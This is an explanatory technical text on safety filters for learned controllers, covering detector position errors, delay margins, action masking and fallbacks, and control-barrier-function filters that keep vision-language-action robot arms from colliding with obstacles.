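SAM 3 outputs pixels, so object positions must still be converted to metres. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) tested this by prompting SAM 3 with thirteen phrases, such as "car" and "traffic cone". The test used nuScenes, a collection of street scenes from Boston and Singapore with known object positions. The average position error was 0.69 metres with cameras alone and 0.63 metres with distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR). A conventional detector trained on hand-labelled LiDAR data had an average error of 0.29 metres. Using text descriptions saves labelling, but the position error in this test was more than twice as large.

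The wording of the prompt also affects what a detector finds. Deniz and Koçyiğit changed their prompt from "person" to "pedestrian" because SAM 3 was also outlining people on advertising billboards. In some detectors, the results for one object also depend on what else the query names. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on forest images in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*. The detector GLIP scored 48.6 out of 100 at finding people when the query was "person" alone, and 58.7 when the query also named gloves. OWLv2, which encodes each phrase separately, scored 58.0 with both queries. Engineers who use such a detector in a safety filter should therefore settle on the exact query before they measure the detector's errors.

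### Measuring the error bound

The error bound ε is the largest distance assumed between an object's detected and true positions. To estimate it, engineers run the detector on images that were not used in training and for which they know the objects' true positions. They pair each real object with a detection of the same class and measure the distance between the two. VSRL's 5,000 validation images are not ideal because they were already used to select the network, but the pasting program can generate a new set with almost no effort. For a real camera, someone has to measure the true positions by other means, such as a laser survey.

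Suppose a detector is tested on 5,000 images containing one hazard each, and its estimates of the hazard's position have an average error of 4 centimetres and a largest error of 18 centimetres. The average cannot serve as a bound because many errors exceed it. The largest error is a better starting point, but the true limit is at least 18 centimetres and probably higher.

If the next image comes from the same source as the test images, the chance that its error exceeds all 5,000 earlier ones is 1 in 5,001. At ten independent images per second, such an error would occur about every eight minutes. In practice, consecutive frames look alike, so large errors tend to come in runs. Conformal prediction turns counts like these into a guarantee with a stated probability.

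The test also doesn't show how large the next record error will be. Rounding 18 centimetres up to 25 allows for a slightly larger error, but not for a 5-metre error from a detector that mistakes a shadow for the hazard. The figure of 1 in 5,001 no longer applies if the lighting, the background or the camera changes.

In the 2021 version of their paper, Hunt and colleagues wrote that there was no method for verifying that a detector's errors stay within a bound ε. VSRL's safety theorem therefore assumes that this bound holds.

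### How position errors add up

A gap depends on two positions. If the detector places the robot 0.25 metres too far back and the hazard 0.25 metres too far forward, the gap looks 0.5 metres longer than it is. In general, for true positions p and q and detected positions p̂ and q̂,

$$\big|\, \|\hat p - \hat q\| - \|p - q\| \,\big| \ \le\ \|\hat p - p\| + \|\hat q - q\| \ \le\ 2\varepsilon$$

In the earlier braking example, a vehicle at 6 metres per second may coast if the gap exceeds 7.5 metres. A detected gap of 7.8 metres meets this condition, but the true gap could be 7.3 metres. The filter has to subtract 0.5 metres from the detected gap before it checks the condition, and the proof has to include the same margin.

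The VSRL paper uses two different error bounds, so the margin can easily be too small by a factor of two. Its introductory example bounds the perception error by ε/2 and uses ε as the margin for the gap. But its general assumption allows each position to be wrong by up to ε, which requires a margin of 2ε if both positions come from the detector.

If the camera has shifted, both measured positions move the same way and the errors largely cancel, but a worst-case bound must still allow for errors that don't cancel. If another sensor measures the robot's position to within 2 centimetres, that bound falls from 0.5 to 0.27 metres.

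Processing time adds a further error, because the objects keep moving while the detector works. SAM 3 needs about 30 milliseconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, and a vehicle at 6 metres per second travels 18 centimetres in that time. The most accurate version of CenterNet processed 1.4 images per second, so the same vehicle would travel 4.3 metres between images. The fastest version processed 142 images per second, but its accuracy score was 28.1 out of 100, compared with 45.1 for the most accurate version.

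### Estimating speed

A single image does not show how fast an object is moving. The simplest way to estimate speed is to measure the gap to the object in two images and divide the change by the time between them. If each measurement may be off by 0.5 metres, the change may be off by 1 metre. Over 0.1 seconds, that is a speed error of 10 metres per second, enough to make a parked car appear to move at 36 kilometres per hour. Over one second, the error is 1 metre per second.

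The longer interval has a cost, because the result is the average speed over the interval and the speed may have changed since. If the car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared for one second, its average speed over that second is 4 metres per second higher than its speed at the end. The two errors together are, in the worst case:

| Time between images (s) | From position errors (m/s) | From delay (m/s) | Total (m/s) |
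|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |

Half a second is the best choice for these numbers, but an error of 4 metres per second is still large for a car-following rule. Better position measurements would help, as would a sensor that measures speed directly, such as radar.

The vehicle's own speed is easier to obtain, for example from the rotation of its wheels, and VSRL takes it from a separate sensor. The braking condition needs only that speed for fixed obstacles. For moving hazards, the filter can use the top speed assumed in the specification. To follow another car closely, the filter needs that car's speed, which equals the vehicle's own speed plus the rate at which the gap grows. The filter still has to get that rate from the images.

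Tracking filters estimate an object's position by combining detections from many images. A Kalman filter, the best-known type, predicts where an object should be from its last estimated position and speed, then moves the prediction towards the new detection by a fraction of the difference, called the weight. If the filter predicts a gap of 10 metres, the detector reports 10.4 metres and the weight is 0.3, the new estimate is 10.12 metres. The filter calculates the weight from the assumed size of the errors in its predictions and in the detections. If the detector misses the object in an image or two, the filter uses its predictions instead.

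Tracking reduces random errors, since the average of four independent measurements typically has half the error of one. Averaging does not reduce the worst-case error, because if all four positions are 0.25 metres too far forward, their average is too. Glare or a shadow can cause the same error for many frames in a row. But a constant error cancels out of the speed estimate, which uses the difference between two positions.

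Deniz and Koçyiğit estimated speeds from images half a second before and after each moment, and accepted an estimate only if the two half-second intervals agreed. The average error was 0.73 metres per second. A filter on a moving car would receive each estimate at least half a second late, because the estimate requires the later image. Their method also sets speeds below 1 metre per second to zero and caps speeds at 15 metres per second. These rules slightly improved the benchmark score, but in a safety filter the first would make a slowly walking pedestrian look stationary.

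### Errors that are not distances

The error bound assumes that the detector finds every real object and labels it correctly. Hunt and colleagues say that bounded position errors are among the most common detector failures, but that there is no compelling evidence that they cover every way a detector can fail. Four other kinds of error can't be measured as distances.

A **missed object** is a real object with no detection. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested the widely used detector YOLOv8 on 2,693 photographs containing 10,777 people. With a score threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of them and missed about 3,850, a count that includes people it detected but outlined badly. When a person has no detection, the output is the same as for empty space, so the controller monitor has nothing to check. Misses are more likely at greater distances.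 In the street scenes, Deniz and Koçyiğit's LiDAR version placed a box within 4 metres of 94% of objects up to 15 metres away, but only 55% of those beyond 30 metres.

A **phantom object** is a detection that matches no real object or comes from a picture of one, as with the billboards. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) tested searches of a robot's stored images for objects that were absent. Methods that did not check the images returned a false match for nearly every request. The false match rate was about 22% for a version that selected likely images and then checked them with SAM 3. It was 32% when SAM 3 ran on every stored image, because each additional image is another chance for a false detection.

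A detector can also find an object but assign it the **wrong class**. SAM 3 mislabeled 19% of the construction vehicles in the street scenes, usually as trucks, and 14% of the traffic cones, mostly as barriers. Confusing a cone with a barrier may not matter, since neither moves, but labeling a pedestrian as a cone would be dangerous because the motion model would treat the pedestrian as stationary.

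A tracker can swap the identities of two objects between images even when the detector locates both correctly. This doesn't affect a monitor that uses only positions, because it checks every hazard in the list, but it does distort speed estimates. If two pedestrians stand 2 metres apart and the tracker swaps them between images taken 0.1 seconds apart, each seems to move at 20 metres per second. When Deniz and Koçyiğit took speeds from their tracker instead of from neighbouring images, the average error rose from 0.73 to 0.96 metres per second, which they attribute to identity jumps.

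Measured position errors exclude these failures. The average errors of 0.69 and 0.63 metres for SAM 3 cover only objects that the system found, named correctly and placed close enough to count as a match. A detector could therefore lower its average error by missing the objects that are hardest to locate.

### Choosing the score threshold

Lowering a detector's score threshold reduces missed objects but increases false detections. Suppose a half-hidden hazard has a peak score of 0.42 and a stain on the floor has one of 0.35. At VSRL's threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the hazard, while at 0.3 it reports both. A threshold of 0.4 would get both right in this image, but across thousands of images some stains will score higher than some hazards, and then no threshold avoids both errors.

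In Deniz and Koçyiğit's tests, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 raised the number of boxes from 143,012 to 277,291. The scenes contained 121,861 objects that counted for the benchmark. Even if each of these had its own box, more than 155,000 boxes would be duplicates, boxes with no object in them, mislabeled objects or objects outside the benchmark's list. The overall accuracy score still rose by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose most for pedestrians.

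The score rose because it ranks detections by confidence, so extra low-confidence boxes barely lower it. A safety filter instead restricts the agent's actions equally for every hazard above the threshold, and a false detection in the vehicle's path can force the vehicle to brake. The threshold that scores best on a benchmark may therefore be a poor choice for a filter.

A second sensor can remove phantom detections without raising the threshold. Deniz and Koçyiğit accept an outline from the camera image only if at least three laser points at a consistent distance fall inside it. This rejects outlines with nothing solid behind them, but also real objects too small or too far away for the laser to hit three times.

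## Working out the safe actions and blocking the rest

Once the detector has produced its list of coordinates, the filter has to work out which actions are safe. If the agent chooses from a short list, such as three accelerations or four directions, the filter can test the actions one by one. Hunt and colleagues call their procedure for this Algorithm 1. In plain pseudocode, each step runs as follows:

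```
objects = detector(image)

if passes(proposed_action, objects):
    action = proposed_action
else:
    safe_action_set = every action a for which passes(a, objects)
    action = one drawn from safe_action_set, all equally likely

run action
return the next image and the reward to the agent

passes(a, objects): true if the controller monitor
                    allows a for every hazard in objects
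```

The filter builds the whole set of safe actions only when the proposed action fails the safety check. Even then, with three actions and ten hazards, it evaluates an arithmetic formula at most 30 times.

The procedure wraps the environment and doesn't change the agent, so it works with any learning algorithm. The agent receives an image and a reward, as it would without a filter, and no signal when the action that runs is different from the one the agent chose.

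### Checking every hazard

An action has to pass the safety check for every detected hazard, and the nearest hazard is not always the most restrictive. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 6 metres per second, with a braking limit of B = 4 and a decision every T = 0.5 seconds, as in the earlier braking example. A wall is 8 metres ahead, and a pedestrian 10 metres ahead may walk towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second.

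| Acceleration (m/s²) | Gap needed to the wall (m) | Gap needed to the pedestrian (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 9.375 (fails) | 12.75 (fails) | blocked |
| 0 | 7.5 (passes) | 10.5 (fails) | blocked |
| −4 | 4.5 (passes) | 6.75 (passes) | allowed |

If the wall were the only hazard, the vehicle could coast. But coasting for half a second and then braking to a stop takes two seconds, and the pedestrian could come 3 metres closer in that time. A program that checked only the nearest hazard would let the vehicle coast and risk hitting the pedestrian.

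### One decision with a measurement error

Suppose the wall is the only hazard and the detector places it 7.8 metres ahead. With the earlier margin of 0.5 metres for position errors, the filter should test each action against a gap of 7.3 metres.

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Gap must exceed (m) | Tested at 7.8 m, no margin | Tested at 7.3 m, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 9.375 | blocked | blocked |
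| 0 | 7.5 | allowed | blocked |
| −4 | 4.5 | allowed | allowed |

Without the margin, the vehicle could coast into the wall. If the true gap is 7.3 metres, coasting uses up 3 metres before the next decision and leaves 4.3. The vehicle needs 4.5 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall at about 1.3 metres per second even if it then braked fully.

The margin can also make the filter block safe actions. The true gap could be anywhere from 7.3 to 8.3 metres, and coasting is safe whenever the gap exceeds 7.5 metres. The filter blocks coasting throughout this range because the detected coordinates are not precise enough to locate the true gap within it.

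If the agent proposes to accelerate, Algorithm 1 without the margin picks coasting or braking with equal probability. Suppose the true gap is 7.8 metres and the algorithm picks coasting. Half a second later the gap is 4.8 metres. Only full braking passes the check at that decision and the next two, and the vehicle then stops 0.3 metres from the wall. With the margin, Algorithm 1 can only pick braking at the first decision.

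### Hiding actions, random replacement and fixed fallbacks

Random replacement is one of several ways to keep a disallowed action from running. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 studies and sorts them by what the filter does with the agent's choice. For a finite list of actions, the main options are to hide disallowed actions from the agent, replace them with randomly chosen allowed ones, or replace them with a fixed fallback action. For continuous actions, the filter can also move a disallowed action to the nearest allowed one, which is common on robot arms.

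Hiding unsafe actions from the agent is usually called masking. The filter first computes the set of safe actions, and the agent chooses only from that set. Fulton and Platzer's cruise control worked this way. With a policy network, the program sets the probability of each disallowed action to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Masking requires computing the complete set of safe actions at every step, even when the agent would have chosen a safe action anyway. It also requires access to the code that selects the agent's actions. If the filter can verify only one or two actions quickly, the agent never gets to try the others, however good they are. Hunt and colleagues avoided masking because the agent would sample actions from a different distribution than the one it had learned, which might interfere with training.

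Random replacement needs the full set of safe actions only after a proposed action fails the check. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tests a filter that also substitutes a random allowed action. A random draw doesn't account for how well each action suits the situation. If coasting and an emergency stop both pass, the filter is equally likely to pick either, even on an open road where coasting would be enough.

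Other replacement rules use more information about the actions. In the shield by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield runs the highest-ranked one that passes the safety check. The shield in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) instead chooses the action that leads to states as many steps as possible from any unsafe state. This should reduce how often the shield has to intervene later.

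A fixed fallback requires the least computation. The filter checks only the proposed action and runs the fallback if that action fails the check, so the work doesn't grow with the number of actions. Krasowski and colleagues note that a fixed fallback is the only practical option when computing the safe action set takes too long. They list VSRL among the systems that use one, although Algorithm 1 draws the replacement at random.

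Engineers have to find a fallback that is safe in every state the system can reach. Mitsch and Platzer define a fallback as a program whose outputs would all pass the controller monitor. For a vehicle approaching a wall, full braking meets this definition. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so the evasive manoeuvre in their flight example is to fly in a circle. Circling is safe only if no other aircraft is already too close.

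The earlier example of an agent with four actions shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose the filter blocks the first action and the fourth is the fallback:

| Method | Action 1 (blocked) | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 (fallback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Hiding disallowed actions | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Random replacement | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
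| Fixed fallback | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The safety proof applies to all three methods because each runs only actions that pass the safety check, but the resulting behaviour is quite different. Masking keeps the agent's relative preferences, so action 3 remains twice as likely as action 2. Random replacement makes the probabilities more equal, and a fixed fallback makes the vehicle brake most of the time. The method also affects what the agent learns during training.

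### When no action passes

None of these methods works as intended if every action fails the check. Algorithm 1 has no instruction for this case and would have to draw an action from an empty set. VSRL's safety theorem rules out this case by assuming that every state reached through safe actions has at least one safe action.

Krasowski and colleagues build the same requirement into their definition of a safe action. They count an action as safe only if every state it could lead to is acceptable and offers a safe action. A system that starts with a safe action therefore has one at every later step. The invariant guarantees this for the vehicle, because full braking passes the check whenever the vehicle can still stop in time.

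That guarantee applies to the true gap, but the filter tests the measured gap. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 6 metres per second and the detector correctly reports a gap of 5.1 metres. Subtracting the margin leaves 4.6 metres, and full braking passes the filter's test. Half a second later, the speed is 4 metres per second, the true gap is 2.6 metres, and the vehicle needs 2 metres to stop.

If the detector now reports 2.1 metres, its error is still within the bound. But the filter subtracts 0.5 metres and gets 1.6 metres, so even full braking fails the safety check. The safe action set is empty although the vehicle is in no danger.

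The car should keep braking here. The previous measurement showed that the true gap was at least 4.6 metres, and the car has since travelled 2.5 metres, so at least 2.1 metres remain. The stop-sign model by Fulton and colleagues covers such cases by letting the car brake at any time without a test.

Two hazards can also leave the vehicle without a safe action, even if every measurement is exact. For example, full braking might be the only way to avoid hitting a wall ahead, while only coasting or accelerating would avoid a collision with a lorry close behind. Fixed obstacles ahead never conflict like this, because full braking is the safest response to all of them. When hazards require different responses, engineers have to prove that there is a safe action for every combination that can occur.

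Uncertainty about the vehicle's own position can create a similar conflict. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies an aeroplane that uses a camera to follow a taxiway. Its vision system outputs a set of possible positions, and the shield allows the aeroplane to go left, right or straight only if that action is safe from every position in the set. If the set includes positions near both edges of the taxiway, the shield may block all three actions.

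Earlier shields judged each action against the safest one available, so at least one action always passed. Scarbro and colleagues object that the safest available action may still be very dangerous. Their shield instead applies the same risk limit to every action in every state, so the system can reach stuck states, in which no action meets the limit.

Rounding errors can also leave a shield with no action to allow. This occasionally happened with a shield that Cano Córdoba and colleagues built for a simulated car approaching pedestrians. Their model rounds the car's distance to multiples of 2 metres and its speed to multiples of 1 metre per second. The car still never violated the safety specification in their tests.

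What a stuck system should do depends on the machine:

- **Stop.** This suits most ground vehicles, provided that stopping is safe with respect to traffic behind. A drone can hover only if it has the space and the battery charge.
- **Continue the last verified plan.** Some controllers plan several actions ahead. Krasowski and colleagues describe controllers that carry out the rest of the previous plan until a new one passes. The plan must end in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still.
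- **Hand over control.** Scarbro and colleagues suggest ending autonomous operation or returning to manual control. They also propose counting stuck states before deployment, as a warning to the designers.
- **Look again.** A new image may not have the same error. The filter can also combine several images, as in the braking example, where the earlier measurement gave the better lower limit on the gap.

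Handing control to a person takes time. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava, 2026) gives typical human reaction times of 0.3 to 1.2 seconds. A vehicle moving at 6 metres per second covers 1.8 to 7.2 metres in that time, so it needs a safe action until the person takes over.

A second automatic system can take over faster. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the earlier Perception Simplex design, in which a simpler program checks laser measurements for obstacles and overrides the learned system if it misses one. The program is guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a minimum height that increases with distance. Engineers can use this limit to calculate a maximum safe speed.

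Looking again also has a drawback, because the vehicle keeps moving until the next result arrives. Scarbro and Mangal's filter estimates how likely each state is and updates that estimate after every action and observation, so it doesn't rely on a single image. They count runs that end in a stuck state separately from runs that end in a safety failure, since a stricter filter often leads to fewer failures but more stuck runs.

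### Allowing for detection delay

In Algorithm 1, nothing moves while the detector runs. A simulator can wait for the result, so in VSRL's experiments detection only made the program slower. On a real vehicle, the coordinates are out of date by the time the filter receives them.

At 6 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds shortens the gap to a fixed obstacle by 0.6 metres. In the worked decision, the measured gap of 7.8 metres would have shrunk to 7.2 metres by the time the filter could act, which is too short for coasting even without a margin for position errors. After allowing for both the delay and position errors, the filter has to use 6.7 metres.

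Sharma and colleagues express the same limit as a time budget. For a gap d, speed v and braking limit B, the vehicle must start full braking within

$$\tau < \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2B}$$

For a gap of 7.8 metres, this gives 0.55 seconds. Coasting until the next decision takes 0.5 seconds, which leaves 0.05 seconds for detection and any other delay.

The detector must also finish before the next decision is due. Otherwise, the vehicle holds its current action for longer than T, and the proof no longer applies. Sharma and colleagues timed the YOLO11 family of detectors with a simulated camera that took ten images per second, which allows 100 milliseconds per image. On a computer small enough to fit in a vehicle, the detectors took between 79 and 126 milliseconds, and the two most accurate versions exceeded the limit. On a server, they took 19 to 29 milliseconds, plus a typical network delay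 of 22 milliseconds.

With these typical delays, the remote server made the car brake earlier, partly because it could run a more accurate detector. But when the network delay rose to 55–65 milliseconds, its braking command came too late for a truck travelling at high speed. Extra work on the vehicle's own computer also raised its detection times to 100–150 milliseconds. A safety guarantee therefore requires an upper limit on the delay, not just an average.

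If detection does not finish within the decision interval, engineers have to add the extra time to the interval in the proof. But replacing T with T plus the delay in the braking condition is not always enough, because the previous action continues during the delay. Suppose the vehicle was accelerating at 2 metres per second squared when the camera took the image, the delay is 0.1 seconds, and the agent now proposes coasting. With T raised from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds, the condition requires 8.1 metres, but the vehicle needs 8.5 because it gained speed during the delay. The filter should predict the vehicle's position and speed at the moment the new action starts, then check the condition using those values.

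Cano Córdoba and colleagues use a similar method in their shield, which stores the actions that have run since the last observation it received. From that observation and the stored actions, it works out every state the system could be in now, given anything the other road users might have done. The shield allows an action only if safety can still be guaranteed whichever of these states the system is in.

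In the simulation, a pedestrian can move 1 metre in each half-second step. With a three-step delay, the pedestrian could be 3 metres from the last observed position, so the car has to start braking earlier. Computing the shield in advance took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) applies the method to shields that replace the agent's action and to shields that restrict its choice beforehand.

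Delay may also come from sources other than the detector. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) also counts the time a drone's tracking software needs before it triggers an evasive manoeuvre. Many systems wait for several matching detections to avoid reacting to phantom objects. At ten images per second, waiting for three detections instead of one adds 0.2 seconds, or 1.2 metres of travel at 6 metres per second.

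## Filtering continuous actions on robot arms

A filter can check a short list of actions one by one, but a robot arm's action is usually a set of real numbers. AEGIS, Hu and colleagues' filter for their VLSA design, handles six numbers at each step, three for the gripper's speed along the three axes and three for its rotation. Even ten values for each number would give a million combinations, and the arm needs a new action 20 times a second. Filters for such arms therefore describe the set of safe actions with an inequality and calculate the allowed action closest to the proposed one.

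### The barrier condition and the quadratic program

The inequality is the barrier condition, the same limit on a control barrier function h as in the earlier vehicle example:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

For an arm, h is usually the distance between the gripper and an obstacle, and ḣ is its rate of change. The condition is ḣ ≥ −αh, where the constant α sets how fast h may fall. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

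To turn this into a limit on actions, the filter needs a motion model. Most have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the arm's state and u is the action. The rate of change of h is then ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u), where the gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h grows fastest. This expression is linear in u, so the condition divides the space of actions along a flat plane, with every allowed action on one side. The filter looks for the point on that side nearest to the proposed action:

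$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot (f(x) + g(x)u) \ge -\alpha h$$

This is a quadratic program, meaning it minimises a squared quantity under linear constraints. Standard solvers solve such problems quickly, and AEGIS takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step. Each additional obstacle adds one constraint.

With a single constraint, no solver is necessary. *ProbeAct* (2026), a method that helps robot policies recover from failed attempts, gives the answer for an arm whose action is its velocity:

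$$u^* = u_{\text{prop}} + \max\left(0,\ \frac{-\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot u_{\text{prop}}}{\|\nabla h\|^2}\right)\nabla h$$

If the proposed action already meets the condition, the maximum is zero and the action runs unchanged. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough movement away from the obstacle to meet the condition.

### A one-dimensional case by hand

Suppose a gripper is 2 centimetres from a box and the policy proposes moving straight at it at 0.3 metres per second. Moving at speed u shrinks the gap at rate u, so the barrier condition becomes u ≤ αh. With α = 10 per second, the value in AEGIS, the closest allowed speed is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 metres per second. The formula gives the same result. The gradient is −1, the fraction is −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, and the new speed is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

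If the arm holds each speed for 0.05 seconds and the policy keeps proposing 0.3, the gripper slows down as follows:

| Time (s) | Gap (cm) | Speed after filtering (m/s) | Distance covered in the step (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.125 |

The gap halves at every step and never reaches zero. With α = 30, the filter would fail. It would let the gripper move 1.5 centimetres in the first step, because a speed of 0.3 metres per second is below the limit of 0.6. The gap would then be 0.5 centimetres and the limit 0.15 metres per second, so the gripper could move 0.75 centimetres in the next step and hit the box.

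If an arm holds each speed for T seconds, αT must be at most 1 to prevent this. Some filters avoid the problem with a discrete-time condition, which requires h at the next step to be at least (1 − γ) times its current value, for some γ between 0 and 1. The table corresponds to γ = 0.5.

Unlike the braking condition for vehicles, the calculation contains no stopping distance, because it assumes the arm reaches each commanded speed immediately. The guarantee in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) depends on how closely the arm's low-level controller follows the commanded velocity.

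### Policies that learned by imitation

Since late 2025, several groups have applied such filters to the actions of vision-language-action models. These are neural networks that take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and output arm movements. Most of the experiments use π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. It predicts a short sequence of actions at a time.

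Most of these models learned by imitation, as Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. People steer a robot through a task, and the network learns to reproduce their actions. The policy doesn't learn while the filter runs, so the experiments test whether a filter can stop a trained policy from causing collisions. They don't test safe exploration, in which an agent learns by trial and error while the filter checks its actions, as in VSRL.

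Training on safe demonstrations is not enough to make such a policy safe. In *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained eight models on 19,664 collision-free simulated demonstrations, then tested them without a filter. π0.5 had the highest overall success rate, but in the hardest tasks that required the arm to avoid a human hand holding an object, it collided in 12.7% of runs after training on 50 demonstrations per task and in 10.0% after training on 500.

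### VLSA: from an instruction to a corrected movement

At the start of a task, AEGIS uses the vision-language model and detector described earlier to find one obstacle, then fits an ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid, with half-widths of 6, 12 and 11 centimetres, encloses the gripper.

To measure the gap between the two ellipsoids, AEGIS places a plane that just touches the gripper's ellipsoid and measures the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If this distance is positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids, so they cannot overlap. As the arm moves, AEGIS adjusts the plane's angle to make the distance as large as possible. This distance is h, and the quadratic program changes the policy's movement only when h would otherwise fall too fast.

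Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has assessed the scene correctly and each ellipsoid completely encloses its object. The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the arm or any obstacle the vision-language model didn't name.

SafeLIBERO, created to test AEGIS, adds obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target object and another with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each version is run 50 times, for a total of 1,600 runs. The obstacle positions were estimated from the simulator's camera and depth images.

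| Policy | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no rotation | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, no rotation | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| π0.5, with rotation | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, with rotation | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The filter raised the completion rate because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles, which then blocked its target. The exception was long tasks with rotation, where completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

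The table counts a task as completed even if the arm hit something on the way. Two later studies repeated the test with some changes and also counted runs that were both complete and free of collisions. With AEGIS, these made up 54.4% of runs in Wilkinson and colleagues' study and 49.8% in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026). Without a filter, they made up 18.3% and 15.1%, respectively.

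### Finding the target from the policy's own attention

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, because its vision-language model is too slow to run at every step. If the obstacle moves afterwards, the filter still protects its old position. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by using a signal that π0.5 already computes.

The network contains many attention heads, each of which gives every patch of an image a weight. One head consistently gives high weights to the object that the arm is reaching for. The filter, called KNOWS, adds up this head's weights inside each object's outline over recent images and divides by the outline's area, so that large objects have no advantage. If one object scores clearly higher than the rest, KNOWS treats it as the target and the others as obstacles. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle.

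Reading the weights takes 0.8 milliseconds. The whole filter takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at 20 steps per second.

KNOWS gets its positions from perception. A segmentation network outlines the objects in every image, and depth measurements give their centres. Park and colleagues compared it with a filter that received one obstacle's exact position from the simulator, but only at the start of each run. Averaged over the four groups of SafeLIBERO tasks, the collision rates were:

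| Obstacle | No filter | Exact position, start only | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

Exact positions gave slightly better results when the obstacles were stationary. When the obstacles moved, those positions soon became useless, and the less accurate but current positions from KNOWS prevented most of the collisions.

### Protecting more of the arm from moving hazards

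AEGIS and KNOWS protect only the gripper, so the forearm can still knock things over. Agarwal and Raghunathan cover the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, each of which adds a constraint to the quadratic program. The elbow and upper arm remain unprotected. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter fits an ellipsoid to the hazard once, then moves that ellipsoid by tracking small patches of the hazard from image to image.

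The positions again came from perception. In simulated tests with six kinds of hazard motion, including no motion, the arm disturbed the hazard in 27.3% of runs with the filter, 35.7% with AEGIS and 65.6% without a filter. A run counted as a disturbance if the hazard shifted by more than 1 millimetre. When only runs with recorded contact between robot and hazard were counted, the rates were 13.2%, 23.6% and 53.9%. On a small physical arm with a depth camera, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

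Agarwal and Raghunathan also measured how much protection the filter loses to perception errors. They repeated one condition, in which the hazard moves 30 centimetres in one direction, but gave the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion from the simulator. The collision rate was 18.4%, compared with 22.4% when the filter tracked the hazard in images and 30.3% when it kept using the initial position. In a separate test with stationary hazards, they deliberately misplaced the ellipsoid. The filter kept 92% of its benefit when the ellipsoid was off by 2.5 centimetres and 73% when it was off by 5 centimetres.

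Exact positions did not eliminate collisions because the filter has other weaknesses. It only approximates how the wrist and forearm will move, and when the quadratic program has no solution, it runs the policy's original action. It also ignores the hazard's own speed. In the one-dimensional case, a box approaching at speed w shrinks the gap at rate u + w, so the correct limit is

$$u \le \alpha h - w$$

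When w is 0.05 metres per second, as in these tests, the limit at a gap of 2 centimetres is 0.15 metres per second instead of 0.2. A filter that ignores w would make the gripper retreat only after the gap had closed. In this example, an extra margin of w/α, or 5 millimetres, would prevent the collision.

VLPSA, by Wilkinson and colleagues, protects the entire arm and includes the obstacle's motion in the barrier condition. It divides the space around the arm into small cells, marks the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation to obtain a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. The filter applies the barrier condition to hundreds of points on the arm and on any object it is holding. By contrast, *ProbeAct* turns its filter off while the gripper is grasping or carrying something.

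On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA avoided collisions in 91.2% of runs, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS and 23.1% without a filter. Without the points on the held object, VLPSA's rate fell to 76.7%. These simulations used noiseless sensor data and correct obstacle labels, so the results don't show how detection errors would affect the filter. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran VLPSA on a physical arm with laser scanners and stereo cameras, but did not report a collision rate for it. The arm twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way.

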